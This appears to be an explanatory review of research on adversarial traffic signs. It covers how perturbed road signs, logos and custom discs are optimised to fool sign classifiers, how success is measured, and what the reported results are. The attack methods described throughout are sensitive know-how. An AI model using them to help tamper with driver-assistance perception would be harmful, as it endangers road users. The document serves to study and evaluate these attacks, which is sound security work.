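# Out-of-distribution and in-distribution adversarial examples against traffic sign classifiers, on digital, simulated and printed signs

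## What are in-distribution and out-of-distribution adversarial examples?

A traffic sign classifier is a program that identifies the road sign in a small picture. Driver-assistance systems use these classifiers to read speed limits and other signs from camera video, and self-driving cars need them too. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer. On the road, such an error could be dangerous. *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that mistakes a speed limit sign with barely visible changes for a stop sign and slows down on a busy highway.

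To make an adversarial example, an attacker adds a calculated change, the perturbation, to an ordinary picture, the starting image. The attack is in-distribution if the starting image is a road sign of a kind the classifier has learned, and out-of-distribution if it is something else, such as a company logo or a plain coloured disc. The "distribution" is the population of images from which the training data came. Sitawarin and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on one system and concluded that out-of-distribution attacks work better against a classifier hardened by a standard defence. They also considered these attacks more practical, because a tampered road sign is likely to draw more attention than an altered logo.

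### How the test system reads a sign

The system first detects signs, then classifies them. The detector smooths a video frame to remove random noise, then runs a Canny edge detector, a standard routine that keeps only outlines. It then applies a circle Hough transform, in which each edge pixel adds a vote for every circle that could pass through it, and circles with many votes count as detections. The program crops a square around each detected circle from the original, unsmoothed frame and resizes it to 32 × 32 pixels. For simplicity, the authors built a detector for circular signs only, but they note that a similar method finds triangular ones.

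Nothing in this stage checks that a circle is a road sign. A round shop logo gets through as easily as a speed limit.

The crop then goes to a convolutional neural network, a type of classifier that combines small local patterns into larger ones. The network computes a score, or logit, for each of 43 sign classes. A last step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Writing $\phi_i$ for the logit of class $i$, the probability of that class is

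$$p_i = \frac{e^{\phi_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{43} e^{\phi_j}}$$

The system picks the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If the confidence falls below a set threshold, the system discards the crop as a false alarm.

The 43 classes come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection of sign images used in a 2011 competition. In *The German traffic sign recognition benchmark*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe more than 50,000 images that vary strongly with distance, lighting, weather, rotation and partial obstruction. Some classes have far more images than others. Sitawarin and colleagues expanded the 39,209 training images to 86,000, or 2,000 per class, by tilting images, changing their brightness and colour, and mirroring signs that still make sense when mirrored. They chose GTSRB over a smaller collection to rule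 out a shortage of training data as the reason the attacks succeeded.

Two networks were trained on these images. The Multi-scale CNN has three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers, and an extra layer that pools features from all three convolutional layers. It correctly labels 98.50% of the validation images, which were kept out of the training set. The Standard CNN has four convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, does not pool features across scales, and correctly labels 98.66%.

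Those figures are for reading neatly cropped signs. On a companion benchmark of street scenes, where the system must also find the signs, the full pipeline reached a mean average precision of 77.10% with the Multi-scale CNN and 81.54% with the Standard CNN. That measure falls when a system misses signs or reports signs that are not there. The paper calls the first figure reasonable, which seems fair for a research prototype.

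### Why every picture gets a sign label

The 43 probabilities always add up to 1, and no class stands for "something else", so the network classifies even a photograph of a cat as a road sign. The highest probability is always at least 1/43, about 2.3%, and it can easily be much higher, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to all 43 logits changes no probability. If one logit exceeds each of the other 42 by 10, the confidence is about 99.8%, whether the logits are all large or all small. This confidence is only relative to the other 42 signs, so it does not by itself mean that the picture shows a sign.

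So the threshold keeps round objects that are not signs out of the results, but only if the classifier gives them low confidence. Earlier research gave reasons to doubt that it does. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits. For 98.35% of the samples, the network gave some digit a probability above 50%, and its average confidence in those cases was 92.8%.

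Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for pictures of this kind in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, the closest precursor to the out-of-distribution attack. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to pictures and keeps the ones that raise the network's score for some class. Within 50 rounds, it produced patterns that a digit classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence, though no person would recognise them as digits. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes was harder to fool. When the algorithm altered pixels independently, the median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although 45 classes reached 99%. When it evolved regular patterns with symmetry and repetition, the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that a class can occupy a much larger region of possible images than its training examples fill.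 They also noted that such pictures might put driverless cars at risk, among other systems.

Nguyen and colleagues tried adding a class for everything else, retraining each network with the deceptive pictures under a new label. This did not help the digit classifier. After 15 rounds of retraining, the algorithm still found new patterns that the classifier labelled as digits with near-certainty. For the photograph classifier, the median confidence for new patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. They guessed that their evolved patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. Because the extra class helped only one of the two classifiers, it is hard to infer how well it would work for road signs.

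The direct evidence for the sign classifier is mixed. In *Rogue Signs*, an extended abstract from the same project, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) made 100 versions of each unaltered logo by randomly changing its angle, brightness and size. Real traffic signs kept their correct label through such changes, with a probability very close to 1. The logos' labels varied from version to version, and the confidence was low on average. A poster for the same project, by Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, gives average confidences between 0.48 and 0.82 for the most frequent labels.

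The labels of plain coloured discs also shifted, among signs such as "speed limit 30" and "priority road", but the average confidences on the poster are all above 0.9. This fits poorly with the authors' general remark that harmless signs usually get low confidence. They name two marks of a false detection, low confidence and a label that changes from frame to frame, and suggest that a system could use either or both. A blank disc shows only the changing label, but the classifier stage they describe checks only the confidence, so some blank discs will pass for signs with no attacker involved unless the threshold is very close to 1.

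### Targets and access

Goodfellow and colleagues define an adversarial example as an image from the dataset with a small, deliberately worst-case perturbation that makes the model give an incorrect answer with high confidence. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) notes that the field has no precise definition, and loosely defines an adversarial example as an input that a person would put in one class but the network puts in another with a high score. It treats meaningless images with confident labels, such as those Nguyen and colleagues evolved, as a related but separate problem.

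Both wordings require a correct label. A logo has none among the 43 road signs, so any label the network gives it is wrong, even without an attack. A definition that covers logos has to specify the attacker's goal instead. This is usually a target class $T$, the sign that the attacker wants the classifier to report. If $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the starting image and $\tilde{x}$ the altered one, a targeted attack succeeds when $f(\tilde{x}) = T$, usually on the condition that $\tilde{x}$ stays within a set distance of $x$, so that the change is hard to notice. Making the classifier read a stop sign as anything but "stop" would be an untargeted attack, which is easier. Sitawarin and colleagues consider only targeted attacks, reasoning that someone who tampers with road signs would want a particular result.

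Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's full design and all its weights, and computes the perturbation on the same classifier it will be used against. Sitawarin and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that a determined person could buy or rent a car of the right model and reverse-engineer its classifier.

In a transfer attack, the attacker cannot send test pictures to the classifier, so they train a substitute, compute the perturbation on that, and rely on it to fool the original classifier too. Here the Multi-scale CNN is the substitute and the Standard CNN is the classifier under attack. Such attacks can work because networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar things. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave adversarial digits made for a deep network to a much simpler classifier, the two predicted the same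 wrong digit in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong. Transfer is somewhat easier in the sign experiments than it might be in practice, because both networks were trained on the same images and the setup assumes the attacker has those images.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

The most exact definition comes from a follow-up study by an overlapping group, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*. Suppose the training images come from a probability distribution $P^{\text{in}}_X$ over all possible images. An image is out-of-distribution if it meets two conditions:

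- it comes from a different distribution, $P^{\text{out}}_X$;
- its set of possible labels has no member in common with the labels the classifier knows.

For example, pictures of handwritten digits are out-of-distribution for a classifier of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. An out-of-distribution adversarial example is an out-of-distribution image plus a perturbation intended to make $f(\tilde{x}) = T$, where $f$ is the classifier, $\tilde{x}$ is the perturbed image and $T$ is one of the classifier's classes.

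For road signs, whether an image counts as out-of-distribution depends mainly on the second condition, the one on labels. A real stop sign half covered by snow, seen at dusk from an odd angle, may look unlike anything in the training set, and a network may well misread it. But its correct label is still "stop", one of the 43 classes, so it fails the second condition and is not out-of-distribution in this sense. It is also not adversarial, because nobody put the snow there to fool the network. It is a hard example of an ordinary sign, and GTSRB includes variation in weather, lighting and angle so that classifiers learn to cope with such cases. By the same rule, a genuine road sign of a type missing from the 43 classes would count as out-of-distribution.

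An unaltered logo meets both conditions, but it is not an attack either. Sehwag and colleagues explain that such pictures are of little use to an attacker because the classifier's confidence is typically low, so a threshold can catch them, and because the attacker can't choose the label. In their example, the classifier for animals and vehicles labelled ten unaltered out-of-distribution pictures as trucks, horses, ships and other classes, with a mean confidence of 0.53. After perturbation, it labelled such pictures as "cat", the chosen target, with a mean confidence of 1.00.

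*Rogue Signs* reports a matching pair of results from the road. The system classifies the unaltered logo as "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59 and rejects it. It classifies the perturbed logo as "stop" with a confidence of 1.0 and accepts it. Blank discs often get high confidence already, so the attacker mainly gains the ability to choose the label and keep it the same as the viewing angle changes.

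### The starting images

For in-distribution attacks that could go on a printed sign, Sitawarin and colleagues collected 22 high-resolution pictures of traffic signs, called the auxiliary signs, because the 32 × 32 pixel GTSRB pictures are too coarse to print at full size. They used GTSRB test images only for some purely digital comparisons. The auxiliary signs include both photographs and computer drawings on arbitrary backgrounds. It is fair to call them in-distribution here because their labels belong to the 43 classes and both networks classify all 22 pictures correctly, although a drawing arguably does not come from the same distribution as photographs taken on German roads.

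The out-of-distribution attacks come in two forms. The Logo attack starts from one of seven familiar logos and changes it so little that a passer-by still sees the logo. With so few starting images, the success rate could depend a good deal on the choice of logos.

The Custom Sign attack starts from a blank orange, blue or white disc. The attacker picks a shape to go on it, and the computation fills that shape with colours that push the network towards the target class. The six shapes used were a circle, a heart, a star, a cross, the words "Hello, World!" and a combination of these, giving 18 pairs of disc and shape. The finished sign looks like graffiti or an odd piece of public art and is not meant to pass for the blank disc.

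The Logo attack solves the same optimisation problem as the in-distribution attack, with the same penalty on large changes, and differs only in the kind of image it starts from. The Custom Sign attack starts from a blank disc, but it also drops the penalty and confines the colours to a chosen shape. If it does better or worse than an altered road sign, the cause may be the blank disc, these other changes, or both.

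## How is an adversarial sign made, and how is its success measured?

A program makes an adversarial sign by searching for a perturbation that causes the classifier to report the target class. The success rates of the attacks depend a good deal on what the program searches for and on what counts as a success.

### The digital attack behind it

Sitawarin and colleagues adapted a method that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2016 for purely digital images. It looks for the altered picture $\tilde{x}$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

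$$d(\tilde{x}, x) + \lambda\,\ell_f(\tilde{x}, T)$$

Here $d(\tilde{x}, x)$ is the distance between the altered picture and the starting image $x$. The loss, $\ell_f(\tilde{x}, T)$, falls as the classifier $f$ gets closer to outputting the target class $T$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two, and a high value makes success more likely but the change more visible.

The program finds a good $\tilde{x}$ by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, but it adjusts the picture instead of the network's weights. At each step it calculates, for every colour value in the picture, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the sum, and then shifts all the values a little in the direction that lowers it. These calculations need the network's weights, so this is a white-box attack.

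The search can stop at a solution that is better than its close neighbours but not the best overall, so when it fails on a picture, a better search might still succeed. The digital success rates are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker with the same constraints could achieve.

A picture made this way only has to fool the classifier as an exact digital file. But a camera in a moving car films the sign at an angle, in whatever light there is, and at a size that grows as the car approaches. Under these conditions, small calculated changes often no longer fool the classifier.

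### The objective for a printed sign

To make the perturbation survive, Sitawarin and colleagues changed the sum. Their program looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$c\cdot\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} F\big(\tau_i(x + M\cdot\delta)\big) \;+\; \max\big(\lVert\delta\rVert,\, L\big)$$

The left half rewards fooling the classifier, the right half penalises large changes, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between them.

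The mask, $M$, is a grid with the same height and width as the picture, with ones where the picture shows the sign and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying $\delta$ by $M$ therefore erases every change outside the sign. Without a mask, the program would use up part of the permitted change on the wall or sky behind the sign, where the attacker can't print anything. A simple edge-detection routine draws the mask, but it doesn't work on every picture. The 22 auxiliary signs are the ones it outlined accurately.

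Each $\tau_i$ is a random change in viewing conditions, such as a tilt. The program makes $B$ copies of the altered sign, applies a different $\tau_i$ to each, computes a loss $F$ for each copy, and averages the losses.

The loss for one copy $z$ is

$$F(z) = \max\Big(\max_{j \neq T}\phi_j(z) - \phi_T(z),\; -K\Big)$$

where $\phi_j$ is the logit of class $j$. The difference inside the brackets is the lead of the strongest rival class over the target. If it is positive, the classifier reports the rival. If it is negative, the classifier reports the target, and a more negative number means more confidence.

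The constant $K$ sets a minimum for the loss, so once the target's logit leads by $K$, increasing the lead no longer lowers the loss. Setting $K$ to zero could be enough if the attacker only needed the target label, but the sign system discards detections with low confidence, so the target needs a clear lead. Because softmax depends only on differences between logits, a lead of 5 makes the target about 148 times as probable as the next most probable class, and a lead of 10 makes it about 22,000 times as probable. When the authors raised $K$, the program found stronger adversarial signs, but the changes were also larger.

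The penalty on the right contains $\lVert\delta\rVert$, the size of the perturbation. The authors measure size with the $L_1$ norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the colour values. They consider it a fairly good stand-in for how visible a change is to people, but they also call the best choice of measure an open research question and recommend studies with human viewers.

The penalty also has a minimum, $L$. If $L$ is 10, a perturbation of size 14 has a penalty of 14, but perturbations of size 4 and size 9 both have a penalty of 10. Perturbations smaller than 10 are still allowed, but shrinking them further doesn't lower the penalty. The method includes this minimum because very faint changes can disappear in printing and filming.

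The program computes the perturbation on a 32 × 32 pixel image, the size the classifier takes. It then enlarges the perturbation and adds it to the high-resolution starting image, so the original lettering stays sharp although the added pattern is coarse.

### Averaging over viewing conditions

The idea of averaging over changed copies comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Earlier work had found that adversarial pictures often stop working after a slight rotation or a change of light, and some researchers had concluded that real systems might not be at risk. Athalye and colleagues put the rotations and light changes into the search itself. Their program maximises

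$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log P(T \mid \tau(\tilde{x}))\big]$$

which is the average log-probability of the target class over all transformations $\tau$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that the attacker chooses. They named the method expectation over transformation. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the program draws a fresh random batch of transformations at each step and uses the batch average.

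The sign attack keeps this idea but replaces the log-probability with the loss $F$. It also measures the size of the perturbation differently. Athalye and colleagues transform both the original and the altered picture, then measure the distance between them in a colour space where distances roughly match the differences people perceive. Sitawarin and colleagues measure the perturbation itself, before any transformation.

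*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes another attack on road signs, also meant to work under varied conditions. According to Sitawarin and colleagues, it needs many photographs of the sign from different angles and in different light. Their own method needs one picture, because the program generates the variation. Their attack therefore takes less work to prepare, but its success outdoors depends on how well the program imitates a camera.

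The program uses three kinds of transformation.

To change the perspective, the program moves the four corners of the picture to new positions and stretches the picture to fit, as if the sign had been photographed from one side or from below. The eight coordinates of the new corners can describe any view of a flat sign. Rotation, shearing and scaling are special cases of this transformation.

**Brightness.** The program adds the same constant to every colour value and sets any result outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. A positive constant imitates strong light and a negative one imitates dusk.

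A sign fills more pixels of the video frame as the camera gets closer, but the system always resizes the cropped sign to 32 × 32 pixels. Resizing can blur the perturbation or add artefacts. Applying random resizing during the search favours perturbations that still fool the classifier afterwards.

The tilt, the dimming and the re-sizing are all simple arithmetic on colour values, so the program can calculate how a change to the sign affects the classifier's logits after all three are applied.

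The paper also lists shadows, reflections and camera artefacts among the things that vary on the road, but its program simulates none of them. For their printed objects, Athalye and colleagues added camera noise, changes of contrast, and separate errors in each colour channel, because they had found that even good 3D printers got colours visibly wrong. They also report that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, which limits how much variation an attacker can include. In the extreme case of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, no perturbation could work.

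### A worked example

The table shows what each of four transformed copies of one altered sign adds to the average when the floor is −10 and when it is −2. In the first copy, the strongest rival class scores 3 higher than the target, and in the second it scores 1 higher. In the third and fourth, the target scores higher than the strongest rival, by 2 and by 5.

| Copy | Rival's lead over the target | Target reported? | Loss with floor at −10 | Loss with floor at −2 |
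|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | no | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | no | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | yes | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | −5 | yes | −5 | −2 |
| Average | | 2 of 4 | −0.75 | 0 |

With the floor at −10, the average is (3 + 1 − 2 − 5) / 4 = −0.75. A negative average favours the attacker, yet the classifier still doesn't choose the target on copies 1 and 2. The search can keep lowering the average without fixing those copies, because raising the target's lead in copy 4 from 5 to 6 lowers the average as much as reducing the rival's lead in copy 1 from 3 to 2.

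With the floor at −2, copies 3 and 4 can't improve the average any further, so the program can improve it only by working on the two copies that fail. A close floor therefore spreads success over more viewing conditions, while a distant one favors higher confidence.

The average can mislead in the other direction too. If the rival leads by 12 in one copy and the target leads by 1 in the other three, the average of 2.25 looks bad for the attacker, even though three of the four copies succeed. The average loss is good to optimise because it changes smoothly with the picture, but it is a poor measure of success, and the authors count labels instead.

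### A limit on location for the Custom Sign attack

In the Custom Sign attack, the mask covers only the shape that the attacker has chosen for the blank disc, such as a heart or a line of text. Without the penalty on size, the program minimises

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} F\big(\tau_i(x + M_{\text{shape}}\cdot\delta)\big)$$

The original formula can achieve the same result if $L$ exceeds the largest possible perturbation size, because the penalty is then constant and doesn't affect the search.

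This formula does not reward filling the whole shape, so some of the finished signs show only part of the heart or the lettering. An attacker who wants a sign that passes for street art would have to pick out the complete ones by eye.

This change also makes the two limits hard to compare. The paper reports the average perturbation size for the Logo and in-distribution attacks but not for the Custom Sign attack, where it would mean little.

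### Counting successes on digital images

The simplest measure is virtual attack success (VAS), the share of unaltered digital adversarial images that the classifier labels as the target class. For $N$ adversarial images $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_N$ with targets $T_1, \dots, T_N$,

$$\text{VAS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(\tilde{x}_i) = T_i\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

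Printing and filming hundreds of signs would be very expensive, so the authors also simulate it. They make $w$ randomly tilted, brightened and re-sized copies of each adversarial image, usually ten, and feed the copies straight to the classifier. Simulated physical attack success (SPAS) is the share of copies that get the target label:

$$\text{SPAS} = \frac{1}{N w}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{w} \mathbb{1}\big[f(\tau_j(\tilde{x}_i)) = T_i\big]$$

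In the worked example above, SPAS for that one sign would be 2 out of 4, or 50%.

The deterioration rate is the part of the digital success that disappears under simulated viewing conditions:

$$\text{deterioration rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{SPAS}}{\text{VAS}}$$

If an attack succeeds on 80% of the digital images and 60% of the transformed copies, its deterioration rate is 25%. This rate should always be reported with both success rates, because an attack that succeeds on only 2% of the images and 2% of the copies has a deterioration rate of zero but is nearly useless. The rate can be negative because some images that fail in their original form succeed when tilted or dimmed. In one transfer test on Custom Signs, VAS was 3.33% and SPAS was 6.00%, giving a deterioration rate of −80%.

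All three measures depend only on the predicted label. An image that gets the target label with a confidence of 0.4 counts as a success, although the full system would probably discard it. The paper reports average confidence separately, for successful images only, and it is usually high enough that discarding low-confidence images should not change the results much. The measures also count every label other than the target as a failure. This may be too strict, because other wrong labels could also be dangerous on the road. In an experiment by Athalye and colleagues with a 3D-printed turtle, the classifier labeled 82% of photographs as a rifle, which was the target, and only 2% as a turtle. The remaining 16% got other wrong labels.

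The formulas above come from the later version of *DARTS*. In the first version, VAS was

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(\tilde{x}_i) = T_i \text{ and } f(x_i) = y_i\big]}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big]}$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label of the starting image $x_i$. SPAS had the same extra condition for each transformed copy. So the first version counted only originals that the classifier had read correctly before the attack. For road signs this is sensible, since fooling a classifier on a sign that it already misreads proves little. For logos, which have no correct label, the condition can never be true, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

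Dropping the condition allows logos and road signs to go in one table. It should not change VAS for the auxiliary signs, because the classifier classifies all 22 correctly. SPAS could change slightly, because the classifier may misclassify a tilted sign that it gets right from the front, even without an attack.

The newer formulas have a small flaw too, because they don't exclude starting images that already have the target label by chance. This can't happen with a correctly classified road sign, but the classifier also gives every logo and blank disc a sign label, which may happen to be the target. The authors chose the targets at random from many classes, so this was probably rare.

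### What the averaging adds

Sitawarin and colleagues measured the benefit of averaging on 1,000 images from the GTSRB test set. They compared three searches: the Carlini-Wagner attack with its usual settings, the same attack with the sign attack's settings but no transformed copies, and the full sign attack.

| Search | VAS | SPAS | Deterioration rate | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
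| Carlini-Wagner, usual settings | 96.38% | 9.88% | 89.75% | 0.18 |
| Carlini-Wagner, sign attack's settings | 97.91% | 46.74% | 52.26% | 30.45 |
| Full sign attack, with averaging | 99.07% | 95.50% | 3.60% | 31.43 |

The three attacks succeed almost equally often on unaltered digital images, so VAS alone gives little reason to use averaging. Their success rates differ widely on the transformed copies, where the usual attack's rate falls by nine tenths.

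The middle row separates the effect of larger changes from the effect of averaging. The full attack makes much larger changes than the usual one, and these might survive a tilt just because they are larger. Part of the improvement seems to come from this, since SPAS rises from 9.88% to 46.74% without any averaging, though the borrowed settings also require more confidence, which may help as well. Averaging then raises SPAS to 95.50% with almost no increase in the size of the changes. A 32 × 32 colour picture has 3,072 colour values, so a total change of 31.43 would be about 1% of the full range per value if it were spread evenly.

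These images are small crops from the benchmark, and the authors warn that the results are not comparable with those for high-resolution pictures. On the crops, the program doesn't have to confine its changes to a mask, or enlarge the perturbation and shrink it again. On the 22 auxiliary signs, where it has to do both, the full attack reaches a VAS of 54.34% and a SPAS of 36.65%. The deterioration rate is about 33%, compared with 3.6% on the crops.

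The authors also tested the attack on the auxiliary signs by changing one part of the search at a time. Removing the tilts and brightness changes lowered SPAS from 36.65% to 6.26%, so averaging over them matters for the larger pictures too, even though overall success is much lower.

Other changes had milder effects. Stronger random tilts and brightness shifts during the search generally raised the success rate but also made the perturbation larger. Using more copies in each average improved success on transformed images and slightly reduced it on unaltered ones, as one would expect from a search over a wider range of views. The amount of random resizing made no significant difference. The chosen settings are a compromise between success and visibility, so the reported rates are not the highest the method can reach.

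### Why SPAS is probably too optimistic

SPAS tests the sign under the same three kinds of transformation that the search used to design it. The individual tilts and brightness levels are new random draws, so the test isn't completely circular. But if the simulation leaves out something that matters on the road, neither the search nor the test accounts for it. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen distribution.

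This also affects the comparison in the table, because only the full attack was optimised on the kind of images used in the test. The gap of almost 49 percentage points between the second and third rows shows that averaging makes a perturbation more effective in simulated views. We can't tell from these digital results how much of that gap would remain in front of a real camera.

Evidence from other objects is mixed on whether printed versions fool a classifier as often as simulated ones. Athalye and colleagues designed surface patterns for 3D models of ten objects, producing 200 adversarial models, and tested each in 100 simulated poses. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of poses, with wide variation between objects. They then printed two objects using the wider set of transformations and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82%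 of its photographs, close to the simulated average, but labelled the baseball an espresso in only 59%. Two objects are too few to show which result is typical.

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022), a much larger test, gives more reason for caution. The researchers collected 14,651 real signs from street photographs and calculated how a sticker would look on each one, given the sign's angle and lighting. They compared this with a simpler simulation, of a kind common in earlier research, that places a slightly rotated drawing of a sign on random backgrounds. In the simpler simulation, they both designed and tested the stickers on drawn signs, much as SPAS uses one set of transformations for both purposes.

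The simpler simulation overestimated the attack's success in every setting tested. With the smallest sticker, the success rates against three undefended detectors were 73.1%, 88.6% and 56.9% on drawn signs, but 39.2%, 38.9% and 28.0% on real signs. The types of sign on which the attack did best in the simple simulation were also often not the ones on which it did best in the realistic version. This is a bigger problem for comparing attacks than the overestimate, because an error that inflated every attack equally would not change their order.

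Lighting explained more of the difference than viewing angle did. When Hingun and colleagues left out the realistic lighting, the success rate rose by 23 percentage points for one detector and 14 for another. Their lighting model multiplies the sticker's colours by one number and adds another, which changes both contrast and brightness. The brightness step in the sign attack only adds a constant, so it doesn't change contrast and may be missing an important part of the effect of lighting.

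The stickers in this test cover only part of a sign, and one design has to work on every sign of its type, so the sizes of these gaps don't carry over directly to the attacks in *DARTS*. I don't expect a correction of 30 or 50 points to apply there.

A smaller problem with SPAS is that ten copies per sign are enough for an average over hundreds of signs, but too few to judge whether an individual sign is worth printing. A sign that succeeds in 90% of simulated views has about a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten copies, so a sign with a perfect score may still fail in some views. Athalye and colleagues used 1,000 random views per picture in their two-dimensional tests. Princeton's INSPIRE group, to which the project belongs, has released code for the search and the evaluation, so anyone could produce a finer estimate for the road signs.

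### Counting successes on the road

For printed signs, the authors drive a car towards the sign, film it, and run the video through the whole system, including the circle detector. They define drive-by success as

$$\text{drive-by success} = \frac{\text{frames in which the system reports the target class}}{\text{frames in which the detector finds the sign}}$$

Their descriptions of this measure are not entirely consistent. The printed formula has "misclassified" in the numerator, which could include any wrong label, but the surrounding text specifies the target class. The denominator is the total number of frames in the introduction to the first version, but the number of frames with a detection in the later version. The definition above follows the later version.

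Drive-by success counts only the frames in which the detector finds the sign, so it can be high even when the attack works in few of the frames processed. Suppose the system processes 40 frames as the car approaches. The detector finds the sign in 25 of them, and the classifier reports the target class in 20 of those 25. Drive-by success is 20/25, or 80%, but the attack worked in only 50% of all frames. If the detector had found the sign in just 5 frames and the classifier had reported the target class in all 5, drive-by success would be 100%, although the attack would have worked in only 12.5% of all frames.

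If the detector misses an altered logo, the attack simply fails, because the car ignores the logo. If it misses an altered road sign, the attacker doesn't get the target label, but the car has also missed a real sign, which may be dangerous in itself. Drive-by success leaves out both kinds of missed detection.

Leaving out the missed frames probably makes the attack look more successful than it is. The detector is more likely to miss a sign that is small, blurred or badly lit, and a perturbation also tends to fail under those conditions. Neither the search nor the two digital measures can correct for this, because none of them involves the detector. The program designs a pattern that fools the classifier once it receives a clean crop, without accounting for whether the detector will supply one.

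Hingun and colleagues do the opposite and count missed signs as successes, because their attacker wants a sign to disappear or to get a wrong label. They take the signs that the system reads correctly before the attack and measure the share that it then misses or misreads. Suppose that the system would have read an unaltered sign correctly in all 40 frames of the example, and that it still reads the altered sign correctly in the 5 detected frames without the target label. The attack then succeeds in 35 of 40 frames, or 87.5%. The same drive can therefore give a success rate of 50%, 80% or 87.5%, depending on the definition. Like the first version's formulas, their measure would not work for logos, which have no correct reading to start from.

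*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* pointed out in 2017 that the field lacked a standard way to test physical attacks, and proposed combining laboratory and field tests. The most useful addition to a comparison between logos and road signs would be the number of frames processed and the number with a detection, reported next to the success rate. Readers could then calculate both percentages. They still wouldn't show whether a car would act on the false sign, because that depends on how the rest of the driving system combines successive frames.

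## Which attack succeeds more often on digital and simulated signs?

On undefended networks, the Logo attack succeeds more often than an attack on printable road signs, and the Custom Sign attack succeeds less often. Both are out-of-distribution attacks, so the digital results don't support a general rule that starting from something other than a sign works better. Attacks on the small benchmark pictures of road signs succeed more often than either.

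Sitawarin and colleagues chose the target classes for each attack at random. They gave each of the 22 auxiliary signs 20 targets, for a total of 440 in-distribution attacks. Each of the seven logos also got 20 targets, for 140 attacks, and each of the 18 pairs of disc and shape got 10, for 180 attacks. The first version of *DARTS* calls the in-distribution attack "Adversarial Traffic Sign" and the two out-of-distribution attacks "Sign Embedding".

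### White-box results

These are the success rates on the Multi-scale CNN.

| Attack | Starting images | Attacks | VAS | SPAS | Deterioration rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 22 auxiliary signs | 440 | 54.34% | 36.65% | 32.6% |
| Logo | 7 logos | 140 | 85.71% | 65.07% | 24.1% |
| Custom Sign | 3 blank discs, 6 shapes | 180 | 29.44% | 18.72% | 36.4% |

The Logo attack succeeds more often than the in-distribution attack, by 31 percentage points on unaltered digital images and by 28 on the tilted, brightened and re-sized copies. Its success rate also falls by the smallest proportion under simulated viewing conditions. The classifier's average confidence on the successful logos is 0.975, so a confidence threshold would have to be very high to reject most of them.

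The Custom Sign attack reaches its target in only 53 of 180 cases. The authors suggest that confining the colours to a shape is a stricter limit than penalising large changes. That is plausible, since some shapes cover little of the disc, but the blank disc could also be a harder starting point. Testing a filled heart shape on a real road sign, and an attack on a blank disc with the ordinary penalty and no heart, would separate these explanations.

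Averaging the two out-of-distribution attacks hides the difference between them. Together they succeed in 173 of 320 cases, or 54.1%, almost exactly the in-distribution rate. On the transformed copies, their combined rate is 39.0%, against 36.65% for in-distribution attacks. These averages depend on how many attacks of each kind were run, so a different mix could change them. Still, knowing only that an attack is out-of-distribution gives little basis for predicting whether it succeeds more often than an altered road sign.

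The paper claims an advantage for out-of-distribution attacks only against a network hardened by adversarial training. For undefended networks, it claims only that such attacks are feasible.

### Transfer results

When Sitawarin and colleagues tested the same adversarial images on the Standard CNN, success fell sharply for all three attacks.

| Attack | VAS | SPAS | Average confidence when successful |
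|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, auxiliary signs | 7.14% | 6.08% | 0.93 |
| Logo | 14.28% | 12.57% | 0.87 |
| Custom Sign | 3.33% | 6.00% | 0.72 |

Each attack's VAS is less than a fifth of its white-box value. The Logo attack still has the highest success rate, about twice that of the in-distribution attack. The Custom Sign attack again has the lowest VAS, but its success rate on the transformed copies is almost the same as that of the road signs.

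The Logo attack's lead might shrink in a system that discards uncertain detections. Its successes have lower average confidence than those of the altered road signs, so such a system would probably reject more of them. A strict threshold would also remove many of the few Custom Signs that transfer. The size of the remaining lead would depend on the threshold and on how widely individual confidences vary around these averages.

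### Small pictures of road signs beat the logos

The in-distribution attack on the small GTSRB pictures succeeds much more often than the Logo attack, with a VAS of 99.07% and a SPAS of 95.50%. The difference is even larger in transfer, where its rates are 47.77% and 38.08%, more than three times those of the Logo attack.

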